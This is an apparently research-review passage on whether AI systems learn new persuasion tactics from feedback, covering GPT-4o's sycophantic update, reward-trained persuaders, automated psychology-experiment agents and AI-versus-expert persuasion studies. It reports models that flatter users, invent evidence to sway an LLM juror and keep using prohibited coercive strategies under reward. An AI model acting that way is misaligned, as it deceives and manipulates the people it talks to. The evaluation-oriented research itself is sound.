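In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

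Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and A/B tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. A/B tests that measure whether users like a model are unlikely to reveal that it has learned to please them.

The episode shows that a company can release a flattering model without anyone intending it to flatter. It is weaker evidence about learning than an experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings. Flattery was also a documented tactic long before chatbots, and earlier models already used it, so the ratings at most increased its use.

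Advertising provides a more direct measure of behaviour. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a model Meta trained to write versions of advertisers' texts. Advertisers had already tested several human-written texts for the same advertisement, so Meta had records of which wording people clicked on more often. Meta trained a reward model on these records, then used its scores to train AdLlama.

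Meta used clicks because purchases and similar outcomes were too rare. By Lehr's rule for sample sizes, if 2% of viewers click on an advertisement, detecting a 10% relative improvement takes about 78,000 viewers per version. If only 0.02% buy the product, detecting the same relative improvement takes about 8 million. Plentiful feedback therefore tends to measure something the advertiser cares about less, and a system trained on clicks may learn to arouse curiosity in people who will never buy.

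In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% compared with a model that Meta had trained only to imitate good examples. Both models started from the same version of Llama 2, so the comparison is a fairly good test of what the performance data added, but there was no control model trained on shuffled feedback. The higher click-through rate also does not show which features of the text produced it. AdLlama may have learned to use familiar advertising techniques more often, or it may have found something that no copywriter had described.

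### Training on changed opinions

Clicks and ratings are only weak evidence of whether someone changed their mind. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured British adults' opinions before and after conversations about politics, and used the change as feedback. Their reward model could only choose between replies that the persuading model had written.

How much this choice can add depends on how good the reward model is and how much the candidates differ. If the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of σ and correlate with the reward model's predictions at ρ, and both follow the normal bell curve, choosing the best of k candidates brings an average gain of:

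ρσeₖ

Here eₖ is the average size of the largest of k random draws, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so eight more replies add only about 15% to the gain. If the candidates are nearly identical, σ is close to zero and even a perfect reward model achieves little.

This may be why the reward model added 2.32 points for open-source models but only 0.63 for models that their developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the extensively trained models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. The reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers regard their gains as a lower bound, because the reward model chose between replies written with the same instructions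 and could not switch to a different strategy.

Training open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues did not work nearly as well. It raised the persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. A conversation may succeed because the person was easy to persuade, in which case imitating the model's half of it teaches nothing useful. The reward model could compare many replies in different contexts, so it had a better chance of separating the effect of a message from how easily the listener was persuaded.

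If large amounts of feedback had revealed strong weaknesses in particular kinds of people, personalisation should have helped. The researchers tried giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. Personalisation produced a small but real gain, averaging 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

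Factual density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the conditions they tested, and 75% among the models with extensive developer training. Across the eight prompts, density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.76, but the link is uncertain because the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers also did not set the number of claims directly, so part of the effect could come from something that accompanies many claims, such as longer or more confident replies.

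More persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. The table shows four changes that the researchers compared.

| Change to the system | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open-source models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training open-source models to imitate persuasive dialogues | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
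| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent information | −0.73 points (not significant) | −2.51 points |

Falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people. Instructing the model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the study, inaccurate claims also added no persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state accurately. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would have an effect of 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average condition had about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

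OpenAI's later version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its earlier one, a larger difference than the researchers produced with their reward model. OpenAI has not published enough about its training for outsiders to tell whether user feedback was responsible. An evaluator should therefore measure persuasion after every major update, even when the developer did not intend to make the model more or less persuasive.

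The clearest tactic to emerge from this training was making more claims, which persuaders have long done, although the extra claims do not explain all of the reward model's gain. The feedback came straight after each conversation, so a reward model trained on it could not learn which arguments would last. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* compares imitation with outcome feedback in written messages, and appears to contradict the levers study. The researchers first trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive texts. They then trained it to imitate arguments from an existing collection. Finally, they used earlier readers' ratings to find pairs of arguments for the same claim with clearly different effects, and trained the model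 to prefer the more effective argument in each pair.

Each of 835 Americans then read texts on ten political issues from one of these three models, GPT-4 or a neutral source. The model trained to imitate arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy model did. Training on the pairs added only 0.03, which was far from statistically significant. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text.

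Outcome feedback may still be useful despite this result. With about 175 people in each of the two groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.30 standard deviations or more. The reward model's gain of 2.32 points in the levers study would be about 0.12 standard deviations if the scale had a standard deviation of 20, and detecting it would take almost seven times as many people per group. The pairs also came from the collection that the model had already learned to imitate, so they may have contained little new information. Imitation probably helped more here because the conspiracy model was a poor starting point. In both studies, the imitated texts came from people or models using ordinary arguments, so neither study gives a reason to think that imitation uncovered an unknown weakness.

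### Persuaders trained against other models

Collecting people's reactions is slow and expensive, so several research teams, including Cheng and You, have trained language models to persuade using the reactions of other language models. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined which tactics this training strengthens.

Their persuaders, two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, acted as prosecutors in cases drawn from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model acted as the juror and reported how strongly it believed the defendant was guilty after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the juror's final belief minus its initial one. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented claims.

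After 100 steps of training, both prosecutors raised a sceptical juror's belief by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 and 0.37 before training. They also invented more than six claims per case on average, up from about one. The number of different misleading or coercive strategies per case rose by more than 25%. Inventing claims carried over to conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which the models had not been trained on.

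To see what the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues looked for 42 known persuasion strategies in 8,800 conversations and checked which were associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for differences between cases, prompts and models. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies associated with the largest changes, but so were logical appeals and anchoring (giving a reference point that influences later judgements). The reward therefore favoured any strategy that changed the juror's belief, honest or not, and inventing evidence was one of the easier ways to do that.

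Inventing claims may be another way of presenting more information. A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence can keep adding facts only by making them up, whereas a chatbot that discusses politics has many true facts to draw on. This would explain why false information helped the prosecutors but an instruction to invent facts did not help the political chatbot.

Other tactics may work only on a language model. The trained prosecutors used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which suit a listener that has to report its belief as a number. A human juror might find them strange or irritating.

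Some of the invented claims were not deliberate deception. The researchers showed the models claims the models had invented and asked whether they were true. Given the same claims, versions from later in training were worse at recognising them as false. They made more mistakes when the researchers put them back in the role of prosecutor. Training had apparently made the models less able to distinguish evidence from invention, so an evaluator cannot rely on a model to report its own false claims.

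One way to check whether a persuader has learned only the quirks of its practice partner is to test it on models it didn't train with. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader trained against Qwen3-14B got its proposal accepted in 52% of conversations with that model, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better with all three than persuaders that had received only instructions. Estimates of the practice partner's internal state indicated that both the trained persuader and its untrained version made the partner feel heard, but only the trained one also made it more open to the proposal. The persuader had evidently learned something more general than one model's quirks. But language models are trained on similar text and in similar ways, so they may share weaknesses that people do not have.

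Training can also teach a persuader to use information about its listener. In *ToMAP* (2025), researchers gave a small persuader model predictions of the listening model's attitude and likely objections. The predictions did not help until reinforcement learning had taught the persuader to use them. On one set of topics, the trained persuader scored 23.0 for persuasiveness, compared with 15.6 without the attitude predictions. Because the researchers supplied this method of learning about the listener, the work does not show that the persuader would have learned to predict attitudes by itself.

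The choice of task affects how easily an evaluator can recognise a weakness. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a persuader as successful when it gets a model to replace a true fact with a false one. A persuader cannot do this by giving accurate and complete information, so any success points to some weakness in the listener, though it may be a well-known one such as trust in apparent authority. However, the listener is a language model, and the title of a related paper by Bozdag and colleagues (2026) is *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. If the targets give way easily, a high success rate is weak evidence of how well the persuader would do with people.

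### Penalising known tactics

Wei and colleagues also tested ways of making their prosecutors more honest. Telling the models which strategies were acceptable reduced the number of misleading and coercive ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger before reinforcement learning began. Training them beforehand on conversations free of such strategies had a larger effect. Both effects faded once the models were again earning rewards for changing the juror's belief. The models' written reasoning identified the strategies the researchers had prohibited, but the models used them anyway.

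Teaching the models to recognise invented claims did not help either. They became almost perfect at it, yet used about as many misleading and coercive strategies as before. Nothing in the reward discouraged them from making false claims.

The most effective change was to subtract 0.3 from the reward for every prohibited strategy that a judging model found in a conversation. A strategy then increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, the penalty had cut the number of prohibited strategies by more than half, mainly by reducing coercion. Invention and misrepresentation were harder to remove. Prosecutors trained with the penalty were less persuasive than those trained without it, but they still improved on their starting point by 26% to 27%. Adding the penalty to models that had first learned from clean conversations by GPT-5.4-mini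 gave the best balance between persuasiveness and avoiding prohibited strategies, with improvements in persuasiveness of 31% and 49%.

This kind of penalty can act only on tactics that the judge checks for. The list of 11 prohibited strategies was based on earlier research, so a tactic that nobody had described would not have been penalised. In the work of Williams and colleagues, for example, a filter against lying led the booking chatbot to a subtler way of avoiding bad ratings. The Old Bailey experiments also used the same Qwen model as both juror and judge, so a trick that worked on the juror might well have worked on the judge.

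Developers who penalise known tactics therefore need to check what replaces them. An evaluator could use a different model and human readers to examine the conversations that are still persuasive after the penalty, and measure how much of the persuasion the permitted strategies don't explain.

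## Testing whether an AI system can design and run the study itself

Training on outcomes can strengthen a tactic without anyone stating why it works. In a deliberate study, someone states a hypothesis about people, recruits participants, varies one thing, analyses the result and uses it to plan the next study. If the recycling chatbot worked this way, it might hypothesise that residents dislike being the first on their street to join, test this by sending two versions of a message, and use the result to choose its next comparison.

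AI systems have been running psychology studies on paid volunteers since 2025. The published systems were used to explain people's behaviour, not to change it. They show how well a system can do the research, but not what it would find if it were used to look for weaknesses in human judgement.

### The first study run by AI agents

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Virtuous Machines*, describes a system of more than 50 cooperating AI agents. The researchers gave it three standard psychological measures: a test of how precisely people remember what they have just seen, a test of mentally rotating objects, and a questionnaire about how vivid people's mental images are. The agents ran on publicly available models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced.

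The system chose the research questions, searched the literature, calculated how many people it needed and wrote down its hypotheses in advance. It then prepared recruitment on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. After the data were collected, it wrote an average of about 7,700 lines of analysis code per study and drafted complete manuscripts. Each study took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, plus about $4,500 for the participants.

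People supplied the measures, put the ready-made tasks online and obtained ethics approval. They also started recruitment by hand, although the system could have done so with a single command. Two experimenters monitored data collection, and people chose between versions of some figures. Explore Science, the company that funded the work and employs some of the researchers, keeps the system's workflows private, so outsiders can check the data and manuscripts but cannot rerun the system.

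The system produced three studies but collected data only once. It recruited 288 people for the first study, 277 of whom provided usable data, and analysed the same data for the other two. It had calculated that the second study needed 120 people and the third needed 566. It never used a result to design a new round of data collection, so the demonstration left out the last step of a deliberate study.

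The findings were mostly negative. Performance on the memory task was unrelated to mental rotation performance, people with vivid imagery were no more influenced by what they had just seen, and memory precision barely predicted spatial reasoning. None of these findings would help anyone influence people. Expert reviewers also found that one manuscript described a link between imagery and memory precision as novel without mentioning related research. Another did not discuss a significant correlation in its results between memory errors and vividness of imagery. A system looking for unknown weaknesses would have to detect such patterns and check whether anyone had described them before.

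The system reported results that contradicted its predictions. In the first study, two of its five hypotheses received partial support and the other three received none. This is some evidence that it was not simply finding what its training text had led it to expect. However, Wehr and colleagues observed that the system's later checks rarely corrected conceptual errors it had made early in a study.

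### Using one experiment to plan the next

Software for planning a series of experiments already existed. *AutoRA* (Musslick, Andrew and colleagues, 2024) presents a free package with three kinds of component. An experimentalist chooses the conditions to test, such as how bright to make a light. A runner puts the experiment online, recruits people and collects their answers. A theorist fits a model to the results, such as an equation relating brightness to the chance of seeing the light. The experimentalist can then use that model to choose the next conditions.

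*Automating the Practice of Science* (2024) notes that AutoRA's ability to make new discoveries was still untested. It also mentions cases where randomly chosen experiments worked better than experiments chosen with a model's help. This may be because a mistaken model can keep selecting experiments that never expose its mistake. An evaluator should therefore compare any system that plans its own studies with one that picks experiments at random.

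Two systems published in June 2026 use Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to invent theories as well as design experiments. In *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents studied why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. They wrote theories as short programs, generated between 100 and 300 possible questions, and kept those that would best distinguish the theories. They put the experiment online, recruited people through Prolific, analysed the answers and revised the theories. The researchers supplied the topic, four starting theories, a strict template for the experiment and the consent form.

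The agents ranked each possible question c by its expected information gain:

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σᵣ P(r | c) H(M | r, c)

H(M) is the uncertainty about which theory is right, and the sum is the average uncertainty left after seeing a response r. Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If one predicts that 90% of people will pick the first sequence and the other predicts 10%, a single answer provides 0.53 bits on average. Theories of persuasion rarely disagree so sharply. If one predicts that 30% of residents will sign up after a message and the other predicts 26%, one resident's response provides about 0.0014 bits on average, roughly 370 times less. Choosing good questions makes a search more efficient, but the search still needs large samples when every message has a similar effect.

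AUTO-PSYCH ran three separate series of three experiments, with 40 people in each experiment. Collecting the data took 25 to 48 minutes per experiment. Across all the data, the best new theory explained 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained, compared with about 70% for the best starting theory. But Prystawski and colleagues describe the discoveries as "largely conservative revisions" of existing theories.

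The three series also produced different explanations that made similar predictions. In two, the winning theories were that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype, while the third produced a theory based on statistical inference. This disagreement would make it harder for an evaluator to search the literature for the mechanism.

### A regularity that may be new

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim to discovery in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. Their system, AutoCog, keeps two competing theories. For each theory, a language-model agent designs an experiment in which that theory should predict people's choices better than its rival. Before running the experiments, the system simulates both theories to check that 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart. Afterwards, another agent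 compares the predictions with the results, and the system revises or replaces the weaker theory.

Participants judged which of two invented products was better, using ratings from experts whose accuracy they could see. AutoCog ran two series, each with ten experiments and 250 people. In the first, where ratings could only be 0 or 1, the winning theory described how people convert an expert's stated accuracy into a weight for that expert's rating. Binz and colleagues had already reached a similar model with Centaur's help.

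In the second series, experts could give higher ratings, and AutoCog proposed that people respond less to a difference between two high ratings than to an equal difference between two low ones. The theory scores each product roughly as follows:

score = Σᵢ vᵢ (rᵢ + s)^γ

Here rᵢ is an expert's rating, vᵢ is the weight given to that expert's accuracy, s is a small adjustment, and γ is below 1. If s is 0 and γ is 0.5, raising a rating from 0 to 1 adds 1 to that expert's term before weighting, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.24.

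Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theory in a preregistered study with 100 new participants. When two products had equal advantages at different points on the scale, participants chose the one with the advantage at the low end 58.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In another test, which gave weaker evidence, a preference fell from 77.4% to 74.5% when the researchers raised all the ratings equally, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to 6.1 points.

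Jagadish and colleagues say this regularity was previously unreported, but acknowledge that it echoes prospect theory, a well-known account of choice in which people become less sensitive to gains and losses as these grow. By the grades of novelty, it is closer to a familiar principle in a new setting than to something nobody had described. It may also count as a weakness, because the study's standard for a correct choice weights equal differences in ratings equally, wherever they fall on the scale. Nobody tested whether an influencer could use it.

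Both teams also tested their systems on simulated participants who followed odd rules. AUTO-PSYCH recovered all four of its rules, including one that treated longer runs of the same result as more random. AutoCog recovered four of six within five cycles, including a rule of alternating between the two options. It needed 20 cycles to produce theories that predicted similar choices to the other two rules, one of which was to rely on a single expert. With real participants, 20 cycles would require 1,000 people. The language model found unusual rules despite its familiarity with textbook theories, but that familiarity may have slowed the search for the kind of weakness that matters most here.

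In all these systems, people decided what to study and which experiments were possible. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, describes fully autonomous discovery as a goal that nobody has yet achieved.

### Finding hypotheses in records of behaviour

A system may not need experiments to come up with a new hypothesis, because organisations already hold large records of how people behave. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) used such records to study how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk a defendant poses.

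Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant from the mug shot alone. The photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that their full model could predict. Jailing rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions. They claim only that a face predicts what the judge will do, not that it predicts crime.

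People cannot tell from a network's weights which features of a face affect its prediction, so the researchers altered photographs to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail while changing as little else as possible. They showed pairs of these images to paid participants, who guessed which image had the higher predicted chance and then learned whether they were right. Accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. The participants then described the difference in words, and a separate group rated real mug shots for the feature they had described. The researchers repeated the procedure with that feature held constant to find a second one.

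The researchers had outsiders describe the images to avoid reading their own ideas into them, as people do in an inkblot test. The outsiders consistently described the first feature as being well groomed and the second as having a heavy face. Judges were more likely to release defendants with either feature. The jailing rate differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the quarters with the most and least heavy faces. It differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

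The researchers checked novelty in three ways:

- They accounted for age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness and apparent trustworthiness. The network's predictions remained about as informative.
- They paid people to guess from real mug shots whom a judge would jail. The network still predicted decisions well after the researchers accounted for these guesses.
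- They consulted staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, to whom the two features were new.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can help find a pattern in consequential human decisions that no one had described. The result for heavy faces is more surprising than the one for grooming, since people already tidy themselves up to make a good impression. The records do not prove that either feature affects judges' decisions, but when the researchers randomly altered the faces in a laboratory experiment, people playing the judge were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced.

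The network found the pattern, but people designed the procedure and put the pattern into words. An evaluator could use the same procedure defensively, by altering a persuasive message until its predicted effect changes and then asking people how the two versions differ.

Batista and Ross applied a similar idea to text in *Words that work*. They combined language models, other machine learning and psychology experiments to propose which features of a headline attract readers. Their data came from more than 32,000 A/B tests covering over 60,000 headlines. They then tested some of the hypotheses on records of another 1,600 A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. This guards against patterns that exist only in the original data, but it is not the same as recruiting people for a new experiment.

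Describing physical reactions increased engagement, while focusing on the positive side of human behaviour reduced it. Mentioning videos or other media increased engagement in one set of records and reduced it in the other. Batista and Ross tested whether their hypotheses held on new records, but a hypothesis that passes this test may still not be new to psychology. *The Language That Drives Engagement* had already found that features recommended by earlier research and industry advice affect engagement with headlines, though not always in the expected direction. A fair test of novelty would need to compare each new hypothesis with those features.

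Language models can also produce hypotheses that are true but familiar. For example, an agent system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) proposed that headlines with words such as "secret" and "shocking" do better because they arouse curiosity, which clickbait writers have assumed for years.

### What a search for persuasion weaknesses would need

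A search for weaknesses to persuasion would need a persuasive goal, access to many people, a quick and accurate measure of the outcome, and permission to experiment. The systems above lacked some of these. The table shows who already has them.

| What the search needs | Deployed chatbot | Advertising platform | Agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive goal | If the operator sets one, or training rewards approval | Yes | If its instructions include one or its task calls for one |
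| Many people | Yes, for the most popular chatbots | Yes | As many as it can pay or reach online |
| Prompt, truthful outcome | Sometimes ratings or sign-ups, rarely beliefs | Clicks, and some purchases | Paid surveys and public reactions |
| Permission | Usually for ordinary product tests | Usually for commercial tests | None unless someone grants it |

Advertising platforms have the most complete set of tools for an AI system to design and run a study. Clicks arrive quickly and accurately record what people did, though not what they believe. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) combines language models with adaptive experiments, which shift readers towards the versions that are doing well. It draws on 17,681 headline tests from the media company Upworthy. Such a system can find the headline that works without explaining why. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) adds explanations.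 It has a language model generate and validate hypotheses about marketing content, then uses them to guide further training.

A deployed chatbot can ask users questions and respond to their objections, but it usually cannot assign users to groups at random or see results from other conversations. Its developer can do both, so an evaluator should examine the developer's whole testing system as well as the model.

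An agent with internet access can recruit strangers if it has an account and money. AutoCog's participants received 80 cents each for six to eight minutes. At that rate, paying the nearly 700,000 people needed to search 50 tactics for a 1-point advantage would cost about $555,000 before fees, and proper conversations would take longer. That is expensive for an individual, but a large company or a government could afford it. Paid participants' reports of changed opinions might also be unreliable.

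Permission differs from the other three because a system can run an experiment without it. Ethics committees approved the studies by Wehr and colleagues and by Prystawski and colleagues, but they might well refuse an open-ended search for ways to manipulate people. A refusal would stop a university, but not necessarily a company testing its own product or an agent whose operator never asked for approval.

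No published study appears to have let a language model choose its own persuasion experiments and run them on people. In the closest examples, AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog ran experiments on people that did not involve persuading them, while Cheng and You trained persuaders against another language model instead of people. A company could have done this without publishing the results, so the lack of published studies is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

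### Testing the whole loop

An evaluator could start with scripted listeners that share an arbitrary weakness, like the modified listener for MindGames. One copy of the system would have to find this weakness by designing its own messages and testing them on a fixed number of listeners per round. A second copy would receive shuffled results, and a third would test messages chosen at random. If the first copy does not find the weakness sooner than the other two, its planning did not help.

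A test with people should use a harmless goal, such as steering volunteers towards one of two equally good puzzles. Participants should know that the study is about influence, and a person should approve every message before participants see it.

The evaluator can test whether results guide the system's plans by reversing the latest result in one copy's records, as in the test of an agent's notes. If that copy and an unaltered one usually propose the same next experiment, they are following a prepared list.

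## Measuring how far people are moved

Every test described so far ends by measuring whether people changed, and the result depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The recycling chatbot, for instance, raised sign-ups by 10 points compared with no contact. If a leaflet does as well, the chatbot has no advantage, and a canvasser might do better than both. If half of the new members never put out a bin, the chatbot's effect on recycling is smaller than its effect on sign-ups.

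An evaluator therefore has to choose a comparison group, decide whether to measure attitudes or behaviour and how long to wait before measuring them, find human persuaders to compare the system with, and check whether the system's claims were true. Evaluators may have made all these choices differently in two studies that report the same headline number.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

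The most demanding human benchmark so far comes from the study of expert persuaders, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations, held between October 2025 and May 2026, in which people or AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the three of four experiments that measured attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, typically talked for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that the researchers could exclude shifts caused by chatting itself or by answering the same question twice.

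The AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, moved attitudes about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The table shows the results for the human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen paid workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
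| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

A human benchmark is of little use unless the people are good at the task and have a reason to try. The tournament began with 1,154 workers and ran for four rounds. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in all these groups could win up to £1,000.

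No individual outperformed the AI average either. When the researchers took each person's results at face value, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, but chance alone would produce about 16.

The AI's lead over the debaters was 4.6 points when the researchers pooled AI results from all three experiments, and 6.0 points when they used only those from the debaters' own experiment. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters also comes from a comparison within one experiment, so coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1. Most of that narrowing is uncertain, because the debaters' gain of 1.0 point from outcome feedback and practice has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

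Limiting the AI to human length and speed, as described earlier, did close the gap (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings suggest that the limits worked mainly by reducing how much information the AI conveyed, though they also made it somewhat less appealing to talk to. Ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much participants had learned from it, fell by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

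The text format also favoured the AI. The human persuaders had to type every message live, because the website blocked copying and pasting, whereas canvassers normally speak to people. The study therefore shows that AI systems beat experts in typed conversation with strangers, but not whether they would do so in person.

### From attitudes to money, and from minutes to months

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts from those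 who did.

Changes in people's attitudes are a poor guide to changes in their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found AI's effects on the two were unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. For the donations, they therefore replaced the general instruction to provide information with one to explain concretely what a gift would achieve. An evaluator who tested a model only on attitudes might miss a tactic that changes behaviour, and the reverse is equally possible.

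In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 rated their attitudes a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so they were freer than usual in how they analysed it.

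The effect seems to fade more slowly as time passes. In the levers study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If an effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, only 1% would remain after five months, but in the other study about 14% remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

This decay makes lasting discoveries very hard to detect. Suppose a system learns a tactic that adds 2 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, detecting that gain immediately after the conversation takes 1,600 people per arm. If only 14% of the gain survives, 0.28 points remain, and detecting that takes about 82,000 people per arm, not counting those who fail to return. An evaluator can therefore test for learning immediately after the conversation, then check durability only for tactics that pass.

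### Why earlier comparisons found no difference

Older research suggested that AI systems and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It converted each difference between AI and human persuaders to Hedges' g, which divides the difference by the standard deviation of the outcome and corrects slightly for small samples. The average was 0.02 in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 0.4 points, with an interval from about −1 to 2.

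This result is now mainly of historical interest. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not answer objections or keep adding facts.

The average also covers studies whose results differ by more than chance. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation reflects genuine differences between the studies. They tried to explain this variation by the model, the topic and the format, and found that AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated five separate effects from only 12 results, and they acknowledge that the analysis may have fitted noise. One sign that it may have is that GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models.

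Earlier explanations of AI's advantage have not always held up either. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) linked part of the advantage to emphatic wording. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than people did and still won. That study paid its random workers on the same terms as the earlier one, which makes the two benchmarks easier to compare. An evaluator who had read only the first study might have concluded that the AI's advantage depended partly on emphatic wording.

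### Why a large effect is not a discovery

The AI systems' 4.6-point lead over champion debaters is not evidence that they discovered anything about people. Researchers had already found the strategies the models used. In the attitude experiments, every model followed a fixed instruction to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the levers study, and the donation prompt also came from earlier research. A model may have adapted to someone's replies within a conversation, but it was not given the outcomes of its previous conversations, so it could not learn from one to the next.

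A model's persuasiveness does not show how much it has learned from the people it talks to. A model that moves people by 13 points in both its first conversation and its thousandth has learned nothing from those conversations. A model that climbs from 2 points to 5 with true feedback, while its shuffled-feedback control stays at 2, has learned something, even though all but the weakest human group in the table would still move people more. To look for discovery, an evaluator needs to measure how the effect changes over time, which a ranking of models by persuasiveness does not show.

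Large effects do matter for what a discovery could do. A system that already holds people's attention and moves them has more opportunity to detect which of its messages worked. If it also had access to outcomes, it would be a stronger candidate for the three-arm test than a system that hardly moves anyone.

### Requiring the model to be accurate

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, it matters whether the information has to be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The researchers' fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and how many of the model's claims the system rated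 false when the model argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
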